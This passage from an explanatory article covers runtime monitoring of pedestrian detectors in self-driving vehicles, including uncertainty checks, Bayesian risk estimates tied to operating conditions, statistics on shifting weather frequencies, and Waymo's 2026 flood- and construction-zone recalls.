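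Another method is to run the network several times on the same image, each time with some of its units switched off at random. If the outputs vary a lot, the prediction is probably uncertain. The repeated runs take more computing time on every image, and the outputs can agree and still be wrong.

A developer can train a second network to recognise unfamiliar images, but Christensen and colleagues decided against this for their method. Such a network needs its own training and safety argument, and they note that it would also need its own ODD.

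The alarm threshold is also hard to set. If an image check wrongly flags 1% of familiar images and the camera takes 10 a second, the check will raise six false alarms a minute (illustrative figures). The developer can require several flagged images in a row before raising an alarm, but false flags often occur on successive images too.

### Tying uncertainty to the conditions

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine information about the image with information about the ODD. Their example is a car that parks itself after the driver leaves it at a drop-off point. The car must not collide with a pedestrian while it is moving.

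One approach starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a person, and traces the events that could lead to it back to measurable conditions. Each condition becomes an ODD attribute with thresholds. Rain, for instance, is light below 2.5 mm/h and heavy from 7.7 mm/h. A Bayesian network then connects the attributes with other sources of uncertainty: whether the training data cover the relevant situations, how much the detector's outputs vary when parts of it are switched off, and how thorough the tests were.

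While the car is driving, its observations go into the network as evidence $e$. If it detects rain, the weather is set to "rainy", and the program calculates the probability of a statement $q$ about safety:

$$\Pr(q \mid e) = \frac{\Pr(q, e)}{\Pr(e)}$$

A much simpler version for the shuttle would use the miss rates of the four cells. Suppose it is night and the monitor gives a 70% probability that the road is wet. The expected miss rate is then $0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 5 = 15.5$ in 1,000, and the developer could program the shuttle to slow down whenever this rate exceeds 10 in 1,000 (illustrative figures). An ordinary ODD check couldn't trigger this slowdown, since both wet and dry nights are inside the ODD.

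In Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's proof of concept, experts supply the network's first probabilities, so a confidence of 90% wouldn't yet mean that the detector finds 90% of pedestrians. These probabilities can be refined later with data from operation or simulation.

They also let a program refine the ODD's limits using simulated drives, and its output shows why someone has to check such limits. Under otherwise identical conditions, one printed rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there isn't too much rain. Another pair of rules allows the car to drive fast in the rain when visibility is below about 2.6 km but not when visibility is better.

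Only the part of the Bayesian network that measures variation in the detector's answers might react to a muddy lens.

### Twice as many wet nights

Fleet A's claim assumes that 3% of pedestrian encounters happen on wet nights. Suppose the operator logs 1,000 encounters and finds that 60 of them were on wet nights (all figures for the fleet are illustrative). If every encounter independently had a 3% chance of falling on a wet night, the operator would expect 30, with a standard deviation of

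$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.03 \times 0.97} \approx 5.4$$

The excess is more than five standard deviations, which chance would produce in fewer than one in a million such logs. On this calculation, the old weight is certainly wrong.

But rain comes in spells, so one rainy evening could account for the entire difference. Fleet A meets 15 pedestrians an hour on wet nights, so the 60 encounters represent four hours of driving, two more than the operator expected.

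A rough way to allow for this is to treat the log as 33 blocks of 30 encounters, where all the encounters in a block happen on a wet night or none do. The operator expected about one wet-night block and got two. If each block has a 3% chance of being a wet-night block, 26% of logs would have two or more, so this result is weak evidence of a change. If several shuttles drive through the same rain, the blocks should be larger and the evidence is even weaker.

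If the share stayed at 6% over 10,000 encounters, the same calculation would give a probability of about 0.3%. The operator would then have good reason to think the weight had changed, unless all 10,000 encounters came from November and the old weight was an annual average.

The effect on the miss rate is easier to calculate. In the original claim, wet nights contribute 0.60 misses per 1,000 encounters and the other three cells 1.75. If the other cells shrink in proportion, the new rate is

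$$0.06 \times 20 + \frac{0.94}{0.97} \times 1.75 \approx 2.90$$

misses per 1,000, up from 2.35. The exact figure depends on what the additional wet nights replaced. It would be 2.80 if they had all been dry nights before, and 2.92 if they had replaced encounters on dry days.

### When to reopen the claim

Whether 2.90 is too high depends on what the developer claimed. The equal test gave an estimate of 2.35 with a standard error of 0.80, so the upper 95% limit was about 3.7, low enough to support a claim of at most 4 misses in 1,000. With the new weights, the upper limit is about 4.2. The test results no longer support that claim, and the developer should reassess it if the new weights persist. The results would still support a claim of at most 5 in 1,000.

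Statistical significance alone is a poor trigger. In a long enough log, a share of 3.1% would differ significantly from 3%, but it would add only about 0.02 misses per 1,000. It makes more sense to work out beforehand which weights would make the claim false, and to watch for those. After the first 1,000 encounters, the operator could reasonably schedule more tests on wet nights without waiting for certainty.

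Haensel and colleagues turn this into a routine. The manufacturer sets an upper limit on the risk before release, collects counts from the fleet, recalculates the risk and runs more tests if it exceeds the limit. Leaving out how severe the accidents are, their estimate of the failure rate is

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{2 + t_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the weight of cell $i$ and $t_i$ is the number of tests there, all without a failure.

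A detector better than the shuttle's might pass 4,000 tests in fleet A's proportions without a miss. The formula then gives 0.99 failures per 1,000 encounters, just below a limit of 1. When wet nights rise to 6%, it gives 1.22. Another 97 wet-night tests without a miss would bring the estimate back below the limit, and no other cell would do it with so few tests. A new version of the software has to repeat the whole procedure.

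The routine relies on a count per cell, so it can't detect changes within a cell. If headlight glare became three times as common on wet nights, fleet A's miss rate would rise slightly more than it does when wet nights double, but the four weights wouldn't change. New kinds of road user can also go unnoticed. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are absent from many older datasets, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. The log would then show only an increase in pedestrians.

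To catch such changes, the operator can have people review a random sample of recorded encounters every month for misses and for anything the specification doesn't list. Abrecht and colleagues explain that ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken, already requires monitoring in the field. This monitoring has to check earlier risk estimates and identify new risks as the surroundings change.

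### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The company recalled all 3,791 affected driving systems because, on faster roads, its cars might slow down for such water without stopping.

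An ODD check would have caught this if the specification excluded flooded lanes and the car had to stop when it detected one. An image check would have added little because the car had already recognised the water. A frequency check would not have helped because a single flooded road hardly affects any weight.

Waymo first responded, on the same day, by narrowing the "approved scope of operation" of its cars to exclude more conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It did this with weather-related controls and changes to its maps. Those conditions had previously been within the scope, so a monitor that compared the weather and the map with the old limits would not have detected a violation. The final remedy was still under development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

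Nine days later, a sudden downpour in Atlanta showed the weakness of the new controls, which responded to signs that a flood was likely. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that, according to Waymo, another of its empty cars got stuck in floodwater before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning and before the company's own triggers took effect.

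A passenger's experience that day suggests the cars also had trouble with the water itself. In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), one of the newspaper's videographers describes a ride in which her car got stuck three times, once after entering a flooded road at normal speed. An image check might have helped if the car hadn't recognised that water, but we can't tell from one passenger's account whether it did. Waymo told the newspaper that weather alerts are only one of its inputs. It didn't answer a question about flooding from a burst water main, which no weather service could predict. To detect that kind of flood, a car has to measure the water in front of it or receive a report from another vehicle.

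Flooding was still interrupting the service in November. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars couldn't get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service across the Bay Area on 18 November, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

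A different recall in July 2026 covered Waymo cars that could enter construction zones on freeways and drive through them at speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The filing gives two possible causes: the cars put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or they failed to recognise the construction zone. In the second case, an ODD check that relied on the car's own recognition would also have failed, even if the specification excluded every construction zone. The operator would need a separate source, such as the road authority's list of current roadworks, and could compare that list with the cars' logs to find zones the cars had missed.
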